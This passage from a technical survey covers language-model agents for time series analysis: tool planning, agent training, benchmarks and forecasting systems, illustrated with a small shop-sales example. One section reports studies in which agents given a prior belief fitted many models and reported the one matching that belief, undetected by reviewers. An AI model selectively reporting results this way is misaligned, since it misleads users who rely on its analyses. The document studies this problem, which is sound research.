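Suppose that a user asks when the shop's sales changed and by how much. A good run goes like this:

1. The agent asks for weekly totals and gets 820, 820, 960 and 960.
2. It calls a tool that searches for one change point. The tool tries every possible split and adds up the squared distances from the average on each side. The sum is 0 for a split after week 2, and about 13,067 for a split after week 1 or week 3. It returns the end of week 2, which is day 14.
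3. The agent splits the daily data at day 14. The average is 117.1 before the split and 137.1 after it, and every weekday is 20 higher.
4. It answers that sales rose by 20 a day from the Monday of week 3 and stayed there.

Suppose the agent's first call runs the same search on the daily figures without removing the weekly pattern. The best split is after day 12, the Friday of week 2, because this puts that weekend's high sales in the later group. The average is 111.7 before the split and 138.8 after it. An agent that trusted this result would report a rise of 27 a day, starting two days too early.

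| Planning | The first call fails with an error | The first call runs but returns day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | The model rewrites the plan from the error message | Nothing triggers a revision unless the plan includes a check |
| One step at a time | The model corrects the call | The model can ask for weekly totals, if it finds the result suspicious |
| Free code | The model corrects the script | The model can write any comparison it likes, if it finds the result suspicious |

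TS-Reasoner would recover from a misspelled tool name but probably not from wrongly choosing day 12 as the change point, because it only checks forecasts against held-back data. A developer could fix this by requiring every plan with a change point to also compare the same weekdays before and after it.

A model that chooses one step at a time can notice that the new level supposedly began on a Saturday, when sales are always higher. In one of Wu and colleagues' sample runs, a trend tool returned "flat" for a series that had fallen from 0.07 to −0.85. The model had the numbers in its prompt, so it rejected the result and ran the tool again on shorter stretches, where it found the decline. But a model doesn't always question a result that looks reasonable. Rechtorík and colleagues' coding agent concluded that its square wave had stopped, even though it could have printed the second half at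 any time.

Chang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for reasoning in general. A single chain of steps lets later steps check earlier ones, but an early mistake can spread through the chain. Exploring several explanations makes it easier to drop a wrong one, but takes more coordination and makes the run harder to reproduce. For a request that comes in every day in the same form, a fixed plan with good checks is probably enough. When nobody can predict what the data will show, it is better for the model to read each result before choosing the next call.

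### Training a model to use tools

TimeART chooses one step at a time, and Wu and colleagues trained its language model, Qwen3 8B, to make better choices. They first built TimeToolBench, a collection of more than 100,000 example runs, or *trajectories*, each containing a question, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. GPT-4o produced these "expert" trajectories. It received each question with the correct answer and had to reconstruct the steps between them, using at least one tool.

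The trajectories then went through two filters. The final answer had to match the known one or, for open questions, be close to it in meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also each judged a randomly chosen step, and all three had to approve. If they didn't, GPT-4o could try again up to ten times. Wu and colleagues discarded fewer than 10% of the trajectories.

When GPT-4o is given the answer, it can easily produce reasoning that only justifies that answer. Human annotators rated 78 of 100 sampled trajectories as fully valid, found a weak step in 14, and judged the other 8 to be plainly justifications after the fact. If the sample is representative, more than a fifth of the collection is flawed.

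To keep the test questions separate, Wu and colleagues removed the trajectories from one benchmark entirely and some subject areas from another, which left 75,400 for training. The training had four stages:

1. At each step in a trajectory, the untrained model proposes other tool calls, and the system runs them. The model then learns to predict each call's result by minimising −Σ log p(result | thought, call, earlier steps). This teaches it what each tool can and can't do.
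2. The model learns to imitate GPT-4o's thoughts and calls.
3. The model writes an explanation of why GPT-4o's call was better than the alternatives, using the results of both.
4. The model learns to produce these explanations along with the better call.

Wu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing among the same 21 tools so that they could separate the effect of training from the effect of the tools. MTBench, the other benchmark here, pairs stock prices and weather records with written reports.

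| Way of choosing a tool | TimeMQA accuracy | MTBench reasoning accuracy | MTBench forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.4% | 35.2% | 3.09 |
| Fixed rule for each type of question | 38.7% | 46.5% | 1.93 |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B | 40.3% | 43.8% | 2.15 |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B with worked examples | 41.2% | 51.6% | 1.86 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 57.1% | 59.9% | 1.33 |

Training helped a great deal and reversed the effect of a long tool list. The trained model improved from 48.5% with five tools to 57.1% with all 21. But without worked examples, the untrained model did worse than a fixed rule on both MTBench measures. A developer with a small model should therefore try a lookup table from question type to tool before using an agent.

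Two annotators also examined individual tool calls in 200 runs. Compared with the untrained model given examples, training raised the share of suitable tool choices from 62.3% to 84.7%, of correct arguments from 54.8% to 79.2%, and of correct readings of the output from 58.1% to 82.5%. When the trained model answered wrongly, 63% of the errors came from inaccuracy in the tools themselves, and the rest came from wrong tools or arguments. For example, when asked whether traffic on two highways fluctuated together, the model ran a trend tool, found that traffic was rising on both, and concluded that they were highly correlated.

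Stronger models may not need this training. GPT-4o averages 59.3% on TimeMQA without any tools, more than the trained model. On the MTBench reasoning tasks, GPT-5.2 with the same tools and a few worked examples averages 60.1%, close to the trained model's 59.9%, and several newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. Wu and colleagues expect the advantage of training to shrink. Training makes most sense for an organisation that wants to run a small model on its own hardware, since it took about two days on eight consumer graphics cards. Adding a tool later takes another 500 to 1,000 examples.

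### One agent or several

TS-Reasoner and TimeART each have one agent, but most systems in Chen and colleagues' survey have several. In 24 of the 35 multi-agent systems, the agents cooperate by taking different parts of the work. A trading system might have one agent for news, one for company accounts and one that combines their reports. In five systems, the agents compete, for example by making rival forecasts that the system scores by their errors. The other six combine cooperation and competition.

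The main argument for using several agents is that a single context can fill up with unrelated material. Chen and colleagues point to this problem in trading, where news, accounts and price charts arrive in different forms and on different timescales. Competing agents can also stop a system from settling on its first explanation. However, a mistake can pass unnoticed at every handover between agents, and each agent uses tokens to read its own context.

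These papers don't show that more agents help, because none of them compares one agent with a team using the same language model, tools and number of tokens. The scores that Chen and colleagues collect come from systems built on different models, and teams don't always do better than simpler methods. On a standard set of electricity transformer data, a multi-agent system called Agentic-RAG has an average error of 0.396, while DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, has 0.390. TRACE, in which several agents refine a forecast until they agree, also shows that agreement isn't enough unless the agents check their messages against evidence.

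On the shop series, a second agent that received only the result "day 12" would have little reason to object. It would be more useful if it had to compare values from the same weekday, but a single agent could do that too. It seems sensible to start with one agent and add another only when a test with equal budgets shows an improvement.

### Three uses of memory

Memory in these systems means stored records that the agent can use at a later step or in a later run. Chen and colleagues distinguish three uses, of which the most common is the evidence log. For the shop, the log would contain each call with its arguments and result. Each call would have to name its series for a reader to see that the change point came from weekly totals and not from the daily figures.

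A *pattern library* holds past cases that the agent can look up, and 13 systems have one. The shop's library might include an earlier jump in sales and its cause, such as a new bus stop. FinAgent, a trading system, separately stores market situations, explanations of price movements and trading lessons, and writes a different query for each.

Nine systems store *analysis strategies*, which are lessons about how to do the work. After the mistake with day 12, the shop's agent might store the lesson to add up daily sales by week before searching for a change.

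Such advice needs a note about when it applies. If the jump had come on the Thursday of week 3, the weekly totals would have been 820, 820, 900 and 960. The search would still have put the change after day 14, three days too early, and the totals would have looked like gradual growth. It would be better to use the weekly totals to find the approximate date and then compare individual weekdays to find the exact one.

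## Answering questions and running multi-step analyses

A single tool call can answer a question about one property of a series. For example, "What was the shop's best day?" only requires finding the largest value, which is 180, on the Saturdays of weeks 3 and 4. Other questions combine several properties. To find out whether weekend or weekday sales grew faster after sales changed, an agent has to find the change, split the series there, separate weekends from weekdays, and compare their growth. It also has to decide whether "faster" means the absolute or the percentage increase. Average daily sales rose by 20 in both groups, but Monday-to-Friday sales rose by 19%, from 520 to 620 a week, and weekend sales by 13%, from 300 to 340.

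Errors compound over the steps of an analysis. An agent that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole analysis right only 66% of the time. In *TSAQA* (2026), GPT-4.1 correctly answered 93.0% of true/false questions about a series' characteristics, 83.6% of those that involved a comparison, and only 54.4% of those about transformed data, where guessing gets about half. GPT-4.1 also did poorly on some questions about a single property, scoring 55.9% on anomalies.

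### Tasks taken from applied research

*When LLM Meets Time Series* (Ye, Liu et al., 2025) introduces TSAIA, a benchmark in which most questions need several steps. Three graduate students read more than 20 publications that applied time series analysis to real problems, and turned those problems into templates for 33 types of task. A program filled in the templates with data from energy, climate science, finance and healthcare to produce 1,054 questions. One question gives 117 minutes of temperature, humidity, wind speed and electricity load, and asks for a forecast of the next 12 minutes of load, subject to a maximum of about 1.07 megawatts.

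Each type of task has its own criterion for success. Several are easy to meet, as the right-hand column shows.

| Task | An answer succeeds if | A poor answer that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast within a limit | It has the right shape, respects the limit and has an average error below 100% | A forecast 90% too low, if the limit is a maximum |
| Find anomalies, given normal data | It has the right length and an F1 score above 0 | One real anomaly among hundreds of false alarms |
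| Find causes, given some known facts | It has the right shape and uses the facts | The right number of links in the wrong places |
| Calculate a financial measure | It is within 0.05 of the true value | An annual return of 4% reported as 8% |
| Trade a stock | It has the right length and loses no money | Never buying anything |
| Multiple choice | It is the correct letter | A lucky guess |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed anomalies. Ye and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 as coding agents, with at most six turns per question. These are their success rates on five of the tasks:

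| Model | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Extreme weather, anomaly rate given | Extreme weather, normal data given | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 87% | 24% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 82% | 9% | 31% | 23% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 27% | 3% | 23% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 18% | 97% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 27% | 97% | 23% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 9% | 9% | 37% | 14% | 18% |
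| Codestral | 100% | None | 23% | 23% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R | 91% | 45% | 100% | 34% | 52% |

Most models could calculate annualized volatility, a standard measure of how much a price varies. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, isn't much harder to program, but no model calculated it correctly even half the time. Ye and colleagues think the models did better on simple or familiar measures. The success rates on both tasks are all multiples of 1/11, so each task probably had only 11 questions, and one answer could change a score by about nine percentage points.

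On the weather tasks, GPT-4o usually succeeded when the question gave the expected share of anomalies. It usually failed when the question instead gave a sample of normal data, which the agent had to work out was for setting a threshold. TS-Reasoner had received a four-step plan that used the sample this way as a worked example. GPT-4o's most common mistake was to mark no anomalies. Its few successes with the normal sample had a higher average F1 than its successes with the share given (0.91 against 0.53), but if failures count as 0, the averages are about 0.22 and 0.46.

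Other failures depended on the task. GPT-4o's code failed more often when the question included related data, such as weather or a market index, and its forecasts broke more limits when they covered several power grids. Limits on how the load changed over time were often harder to meet than a maximum load. When given weather data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 88% of questions that set a maximum load but only 29% of those that limited variability. Only DeepSeek-R did consistently better than chance on the multiple-choice questions about finance.

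A model can also have a high success rate without doing the task well. Llama 3.1 has the best rate for trading, but it probably hardly traded, since its average return and maximum drawdown were both 0.00. In a sample run on finding causes, DeepSeek-R was given the fact that 20% of the 20 possible links between five variables were real. It marked the four pairs with the strongest correlation between one variable and the next value of the other, and 84% of the 25 cells in its answer grid were right. If four links were real, it found two of them and marked two that weren't real. An empty grid would also have been 84% right, although it would have failed the check on using the known facts.

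### Conversations of several turns

Each TSAIA task is a single question, but a business owner who learns that sales went up will probably ask when, why and how much stock to order. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 conversations in which later questions build on earlier results, with 60 at each of four levels. The levels range from exploring the data over 3 to 10 turns (level 1) to reaching a decision over 12 to 20 turns (level 4).

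Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations and short programs to go with them. Kong and colleagues got the correct numbers by running code on the data, so a figure invented in the model's text couldn't become the answer. But the model chose the methods in its programs. GPT-5.4 and one person reviewed each conversation. If the model had fitted a straight line to a series with a jump and neither reviewer had objected, the slope could have been recorded as the correct answer.

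Some of the user's turns test how the agent responds to correction. In 80 conversations, the user's hints point to a sound method. In another 40, the user makes at least one plausible but wrong suggestion, and the agent is supposed to disagree and cite evidence. For the shop, the user might insist that sales are climbing steadily and ask the agent to extend the line. The models scored between 55.9 and 69.6 out of 100 for adapting to such turns. The score reflects whether the agent changes its method, settings or wording, so an agent that gave in to bad advice might also get credit. The user's turns are scripted, so the user can't notice a mistake and point it out.

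Each main score below is the average of four measures: numerical accuracy, coverage of the key facts, quality of the analysis, and code. Level 4 adds a fifth measure, the quality of the decision. None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers.

| Model, with code | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall | Numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 49.1 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 18.2 |
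| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 38.3 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 48.9 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 47.2 | 33.6 | 32.4 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.3 | 33.4 | 31.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 44.1 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 35.2 | 15.3 |

Scores rise slightly at level 4 because that level adds a decision measure, on which the models do well. On a subset of 100 conversations, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 37.0 at level 3 and 38.8 at level 4, but its level 4 score would have been 32.7 without the decision measure. Its numerical accuracy fell with each level, from 31.2 to 16.7, 12.9 and 10.4.

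This doesn't prove that long conversations make agents less accurate, because the questions also get harder at higher levels. Kong and colleagues partly blame memory for the decline, but their detailed scores suggest otherwise. The models scored 81 to 89 for using earlier results and 94 to 100 for doing the steps in a valid order. They scored only 22 to 27 for reading the properties of the data, and about 20 for choosing settings such as a seasonal period or a threshold. If an agent misreads the series early on, its later answers can be wrong even if it remembers every earlier result.

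The low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent loses points for omitting facts in the reference answer even if everything it states is true. However, the code score can overstate an agent's ability, because half of it is for running without errors.

Kong and colleagues also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a library of 226 ready-made analysis routines, which raised its overall score on the subset from 39.4 to 44.9. The quality of its analysis, as judged by GPT-5.4, rose from 34.9 to 60.6, but its numerical accuracy fell slightly, from 17.8 to 17.3. The routines apparently helped GPT-5.3-Codex write a more convincing report without helping it get more of the numbers right.

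Agents scored much higher on a later benchmark, but the two benchmarks use different scales, so the results don't show that agents improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took both tests and scored 40.4 on the first and 82.4 on the second. The later benchmark, *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), used 60 real series of reports, such as those on El Niño, and had agents answer the same questions each time new data came out. GPT-5.4 scored 86.0 overall. All six models scored above 92 on easy tasks, which ask about the current state of the data, but the best score on hard tasks, which involve explaining changes and forecasting, was 72.7.

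More tools don't guarantee better answers. In *TS-Skill* (2026), GPT-5.4 with time series tools got 72% of multiple-choice questions right, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 78%.

### A straight line through a jump

Suppose that the owner asks whether the shop's sales are growing, and the agent fits a straight line to the 28 daily figures. With t as the day number, which averages 14.5, the slope is

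Σ(t − 14.5)(y(t) − ȳ) / Σ(t − 14.5)² = 3,000 / 1,827 ≈ 1.64.

The agent reports that daily sales are growing by 1.64 a day, or about 11.5 a week. Standard software also gives a *p-value* of about 0.003. This is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no trend and the other assumptions of the test held. Those assumptions don't hold here, because the errors around the line repeat every seven days.

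The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is wrong because daily sales rose only once, by 20. That jump accounts for 1,960 of the 3,000 in the numerator, or 1.07 of the slope. The other 0.57 comes from the weekly pattern. Each week starts with quiet days and ends with busy ones, so the series does too, which tilts the line upwards. If the 28 days had run from Saturday to Friday, with the same jump halfway, the slope would have been 0.63.

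The mistake would be expensive if the owner used the line to order stock. The line predicts 1,091 sales in week 5, but the shop would sell 960 if it stayed at its new level.

A second call that compared the same weekdays a week apart would have revealed the problem, because the two explanations predict different results:

| Change from the same weekday a week earlier | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
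| Steady growth, at the rate of the line | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| One jump | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Shop series | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A second call would have helped only if it didn't share the flaw of the first method. A cautious agent might fit separate lines to the first two weeks and the last two, to check for growth in both. It would get a slope of 2.29 in each half, even though the only variation within each half is the weekly pattern. The weekend effect tilts the fitted line even more in a short series than in a long one, so the check would seem to confirm the growth.

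Current models make this kind of mistake on real data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the tumour's purity. The model identified a few extreme values but fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a strong relationship that came from those points. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

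The data in that example are not a time series, but the failure is the same, because the code ran and the method was wrong. Miao and colleagues built a benchmark of 425 such tasks and trained a small open model on synthetic ones. The training examples followed a fixed order in which the agent explored the data and checked a possible method's assumptions before running the analysis. The trained model did better than GPT-5.4 on the benchmark, but its training also rewarded correct results, so its performance can't be attributed to the fixed order alone.

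### Running many tests and reporting one

An agent that keeps trying other methods can also find effects that aren't real. If it runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. A reader can apply it only if the agent reports all 20 tests. The correction also wouldn't have prevented the straight-line mistake, which took only one test.

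Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied what agents do when they can try many analyses. The study covered four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and used data from surveys and health studies. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Each agent also received an instruction to analyze the data rigorously and a short paragraph that gave it a prior belief about the answer.

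Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results, even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link. Their results were nearly the same in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents chose new models based on earlier results, and again when they picked which one to report. Reading the reports would not have revealed this. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of them, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they checked.

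A user can easily supply such a belief by accident, for example by asking the agent to confirm that a new window display is working. But agents can also disagree even when the user doesn't suggest an answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund, and their results varied in much the same way as human teams' results do.

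Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and recording all of them. One agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 runs would cost about $34, which is too much for a daily question about sales but reasonable for a decision about opening a second shop. A high m-value doesn't prove that a result is right, because most of the agents could make the same mistake.

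### Working practice

The agent should first restate the question as a quantity to calculate. "Are sales growing?" could become "How much did each day's sales change from the same day a week earlier?" If two readings would give different answers, as when weekend and weekday sales move in opposite directions, the agent can ask the user or report both.

Even when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance, agents with opposing beliefs reached different results. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also received the quantity in advance, and *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that their conclusions varied about as much as human analysts' did. An agent should therefore also choose its method before it sees the result. It can first look for gaps and a weekly cycle, then record in its evidence log which test it will run and what result would count as growth. If it changes the plan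 later, the log shows what it had already seen.

A user could still delete the log and start again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) similarly argues that registering a plan in the usual way offers little protection in research with language models, because anyone can rerun and revise an analysis immediately. With a time series, the next readings can provide a fairer test. If the agent records both predictions before week 5 begins, a total near 960 will support the jump, and a total near 1,091 will support the line.

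Before answering, the agent should think of at least one rival explanation, write down what each predicts, and choose a tool call for which the predictions differ. A developer can require this step in the prompt or, for common questions, build the comparison into the tool. For example, a trend tool for shop data could always return the weekday differences with the slope.

The answer should state how many tests the agent ran, including any it abandoned, and what each one found. Having the software count the tests from the evidence log is safer than relying on the model's memory. For the shop, the agent could add that it ran two analyses, and that the weekday comparison ruled out the steady growth suggested by the first, a straight-line fit.

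## Forecasting

An owner has to order stock for week 5 before knowing whether sales will stay level or keep climbing, so the agent has to forecast. Its language model can produce the numbers itself, as GPT-3 did for Gruver and colleagues. Alternatively, it can choose among forecasts from statistical programs and foundation models, combine them, or adjust them for something missing from their input data, such as a street festival on Saturday.

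An agent's adjustment can make a forecast worse. *CastFlow* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the original forecast is too low by e and the agent adds Δ, the squared error changes by Δ² − 2eΔ. The forecast improves only if Δ has the same sign as e and is less than twice its size, so the agent has to judge the size of an effect as well as its direction. For example, if sales in week 5 are 2 a day higher than in week 4, a forecast that repeats week 4 is 2 too low. Adding 3 a day cuts the error to 1, but adding 5 raises it to 3.

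### Forecasters that did as well without their language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three popular non-agent forecasters, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. Each was a network that turned the series into vectors, passed them through a language model and converted the result into a forecast. Tan and colleagues made three simpler versions of each forecaster, one without the language model and two that replaced it with different small, untrained components, which then learned from the series alone.

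One study compared Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll with simpler versions of each on 13 datasets, using two error measures, which makes 26 comparisons per model. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

These counts are tilted towards the simpler versions, because there are three of them against one original. If all four versions were equally good, a simpler one would come first by chance in 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons, so the result for OneFitsAll shows no difference. Removing the language model from Time-LLM, without replacing it, lowered the mean absolute error on 8 of the 13 datasets. The safest conclusion is that the language models made no useful difference to accuracy. The simpler versions also cut training and running time by up to three orders of magnitude.

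That finding still seems right for forecasts by this kind of network from numbers alone. In *Nexus*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained Time-LLM and OneFitsAll to forecast city temperatures, with average errors of 3.04°C and 2.91°C. The foundation model Chronos-2 had an error of 2.66°C without training on those data. But Tan and colleagues expected language models to be more useful for tasks that involve reading text, and results from agents have since provided evidence for this.

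### Measuring a forecast with MASE

An error of 12 sales a day could be excellent or terrible, depending on how much sales vary. The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) divides a forecast's average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the past data. For a season of m steps, a history of n values and a forecast of H steps,

MASE = [ (1/H) Σ |actual − forecast| ] / [ (1/(n − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)| ].

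The lower sum runs over the history, from t = m + 1 to n. The shop series has 28 days and a season of 7, so there are 21 differences between a day and the same weekday a week earlier. Seven of them are 20 and the rest are 0, which gives a scale of 140/21, or about 6.67. If sales in week 5 are 2 a day above week 4, three simple forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast for week 5 | Monday (actual 122) | Average error | MASE |
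|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive: repeat week 4 | 120 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Average of the same weekday over four weeks | 110 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Straight line through the 28 days | 151 | 23.6 | 3.5 |

The weekday average does badly because half of its data come from before the jump. A forecast with a MASE below 1 doesn't necessarily beat the seasonal naive forecast, which scored 0.3 here, so an agent with a MASE of 0.6 would have twice the error of copying last week's sales. Conversely, the best method tested can have a MASE far above 1. On daily COVID deaths, the best one that Das and colleagues tested had a MASE of 29.84, probably because deaths were rising much faster in the test period than in the history.

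The GIFT-Eval benchmark, which has a public leaderboard, corrects for this by dividing each method's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same data, and then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. On this measure, the weekday average scores 6 on the shop series and the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.

### How Nexus combines three forecasts

Nexus uses a language model both to choose a numerical forecaster and to produce forecasts of its own:

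1. The model studies the history and a set of dated news records with plots, searches and a tool that finds change points. It writes a profile of the series' past breaks and their likely causes. It then picks a foundation model that did well on past data, or writes its own forecasting program, to make a forecast from the numbers alone. Das and colleagues call this forecast the *anchor*.
2. The model makes two more forecasts that take the text into account. For the "macro" forecast, it decides on the overall shape before writing any numbers. For the "micro" forecast, it predicts the values directly and concentrates on recent events. Nexus tries both on earlier periods and refines their instructions.
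3. A formula combines the three forecasts and gives more weight to those with smaller past errors.

For a single day, with an anchor π and text-based forecasts q₁ and q₂ whose past errors have variances σ², ω₁² and ω₂², the formula is

(π/(τσ²) + q₁/ω₁² + q₂/ω₂²) / (1/(τσ²) + 1/ω₁² + 1/ω₂²).

Das and colleagues set τ to 0.25, which gives the anchor four times the weight that its past errors alone would justify. Suppose the anchor for the shop's next Saturday is 180, the two text-based forecasts are 200 and 220 because of the festival, and all three have had an error variance of 100. The combined forecast is (7.2 + 2 + 2.2) / 0.06 = 190. The full version uses matrices to account for errors that persist from one step to the next.

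The main test used LEAF, a benchmark that pairs recent series with dated events. The table gives average errors, in degrees for temperature and in percent for the rest.

| Task | Best foundation model | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, with the events | Nexus with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| City temperature, 72 hours | 2.66 | 3.07 | 1.97 |
| Electricity load, 72 hours | 6.19 | 6.90 | 5.31 |
| Share prices, 3 days | 2.04 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
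| Share prices, 7 days | 3.11 | 3.41 | 2.99 |
| Commodity prices, 3 days | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Commodity prices, 7 days | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.43 |

Nexus's error was 26% lower than the best foundation model's on temperature and 14% lower on electricity. Part of this gain comes from the event records, which the foundation models didn't get. Gemini did get them and was still worse than the best foundation model on five of the six tasks, so the combination also matters. The gains on prices are small. For seven-day share prices, TimesNet, an older network trained on those markets, had an error of 2.95%, slightly lower than Nexus's, although the paper claims that Nexus matches or beats the strongest baseline everywhere.

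Most of the benefit of combining forecasts seems to come from plain averaging. With equal weights and no tuning on past periods, the temperature error was 2.06°C, still far below the foundation models' errors. Averaging works well when forecasts make different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is (1 + ρ)/2 times theirs. The foundation models' errors correlated at 0.86 to 0.94 with each other, and at 0.9, averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error by only 2.5%. On temperature and electricity, the text-based forecasts' errors correlated at 0.31 to 0.51 with the foundation models' errors, and at 0.4 the reduction is 16%.

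Nexus takes a lot of computation. A new forecast needs one agent for the profile, two for the text-based forecasts, and repeated runs on past periods to tune those two, while a foundation model needs a single pass. The tuned instructions can be reused for later forecasts of the same series, so the extra computation is easier to justify for a few important series than for every product in a shop.

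### CastFlow and TimeSeriesScientist

CastFlow uses two language models. Before any testing, Grok 4, a general-purpose model from xAI, tries several tool plans on each training example, and the system stores the plan with the smallest error. For a new series, Grok 4 looks up similar cases and plans which diagnostic tools to run. One compulsory tool combines forecasts from a pool of models, weighting each in proportion to e^(−L), where L is the model's past error on similar data. Two models with past errors of 0.3 and 1.8 would get weights of 82% and 18%. Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to improve on the combined forecast, then revises it. Grok 4 checks the revision against the diagnostics and can trigger another attempt. If no attempt produces a valid forecast, the system uses the combined one.

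Pan and colleagues compared CastFlow with 21 other methods on ten datasets, and it had the smallest errors on nine. Its mean squared error was 25% below the best competitor's for river flow and 11% below for wind power, but only 0.2% below for hourly transformer temperatures. On the tenth dataset, prices from the American electricity market PJM, the foundation model Chronos had a smaller error than CastFlow, 25.70 against 27.45. CastFlow could also use forecasts of related quantities, such as grid load, while some of its competitors received only the series itself.

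Removing the tool that supplies the combined forecast raised CastFlow's squared error on wind power by 58%, so CastFlow depends heavily on other models. More diagnostics didn't always help, since removing the tools that summarize statistics and data quality improved its forecasts of French electricity prices by about 5%. Tan and colleagues' question also remains open here, because the five models that Pan and colleagues compared in the role of Qwen3-4B were all language models. A small network without any language training might do just as well.

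*TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a human forecaster among four agents. The Curator repairs missing values and outliers and draws charts. The Planner picks candidate models from a library and tunes them on held-out data. The Forecaster chooses the best model or a way of averaging them, and the Reporter explains the result. Using GPT-4o, the system reduced the average error by 10.4% compared with statistical models and by 38.2% compared with language models that forecast directly.

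Direct forecasts from language models were a weak baseline. GPT-4o's forecasts had an average percentage error of 184% on one of the transformer datasets. When Pan and colleagues ran TimeSeriesScientist on their ten datasets, its squared error was higher than Chronos's on eight and higher than that of the simple linear forecaster DLinear on all ten. They were testing a competitor, so the result calls for some caution, but a gap this consistent is hard to dismiss.

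### Agents on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard

The GIFT-Eval benchmark contains more than 144,000 time series from 24 datasets, with no accompanying text. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) reports that an entry built with its open-source framework had the best overall results on GIFT-Eval among the publicly reproducible methods at the time.

TimeCopilot includes an agent that measures trend, seasonality and stationarity, tests simple models on past data, moves to complex ones only when necessary, and forecasts with the best model. But the leaderboard entry came from a fixed rule that took the median of the forecasts from three foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex. Running it on the whole benchmark cost about $24 in computing, or roughly a sixtieth of a cent per series. The result is good evidence for combining foundation models, but it doesn't show that a language model should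 decide how to combine them.

Das and colleagues found the full benchmark too expensive for Nexus, so they used five of its configurations, which cover births, COVID deaths, hospital admissions and sales. Relative to the seasonal naive forecast, Nexus scored 0.513 and the best foundation model, TimesFM-3.0, scored 0.537 (lower is better). This lead is small and comes from only five configurations. The data are also older than Gemini's training data, so Gemini may have seen some of the outcomes.

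### Forecasts that depend on events

*TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao et al., 2026) tested agents on 191 series from retail, healthcare, energy and physical experiments. The agents had to describe the past, forecast without context, answer questions that combined the past with a text description, and forecast when told about an upcoming event. The retail and energy data had no reliable record of events, so Weng and colleagues invented some and simulated their effects.

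The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what would happen after an event, such as whether the trend would change. The model answered either directly or inside one of four agent frameworks.

| Domain | Direct answer | TimeSeriesScientist | AgentScope | MetaGPT | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 14% | 57% | 19% | 14% | 31% |
| Energy | 36% | 27% | 35% | 31% | 31% |
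| Physical experiments | 26% | 3% | 32% | 16% | 27% |
| Healthcare | 30% | 23% | 23% | 26% | 23% |

No framework helped consistently, and the direct answer was best in two domains. TimeSeriesScientist had exactly the same accuracy with and without the event description in every domain except energy, so it probably made little use of the descriptions.

A low forecast error didn't guarantee accurate answers to questions about the future. On retail data without context, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.12 when it answered directly, and its accuracy on these questions was 52%. With MetaGPT, its error was similar, at 0.13, but its accuracy was only 9%. Some of the other forecast errors are hard to compare. AgentScope had the lowest error on energy data without context, but its success rate was only 5%, and the error apparently covers only the successful forecasts.

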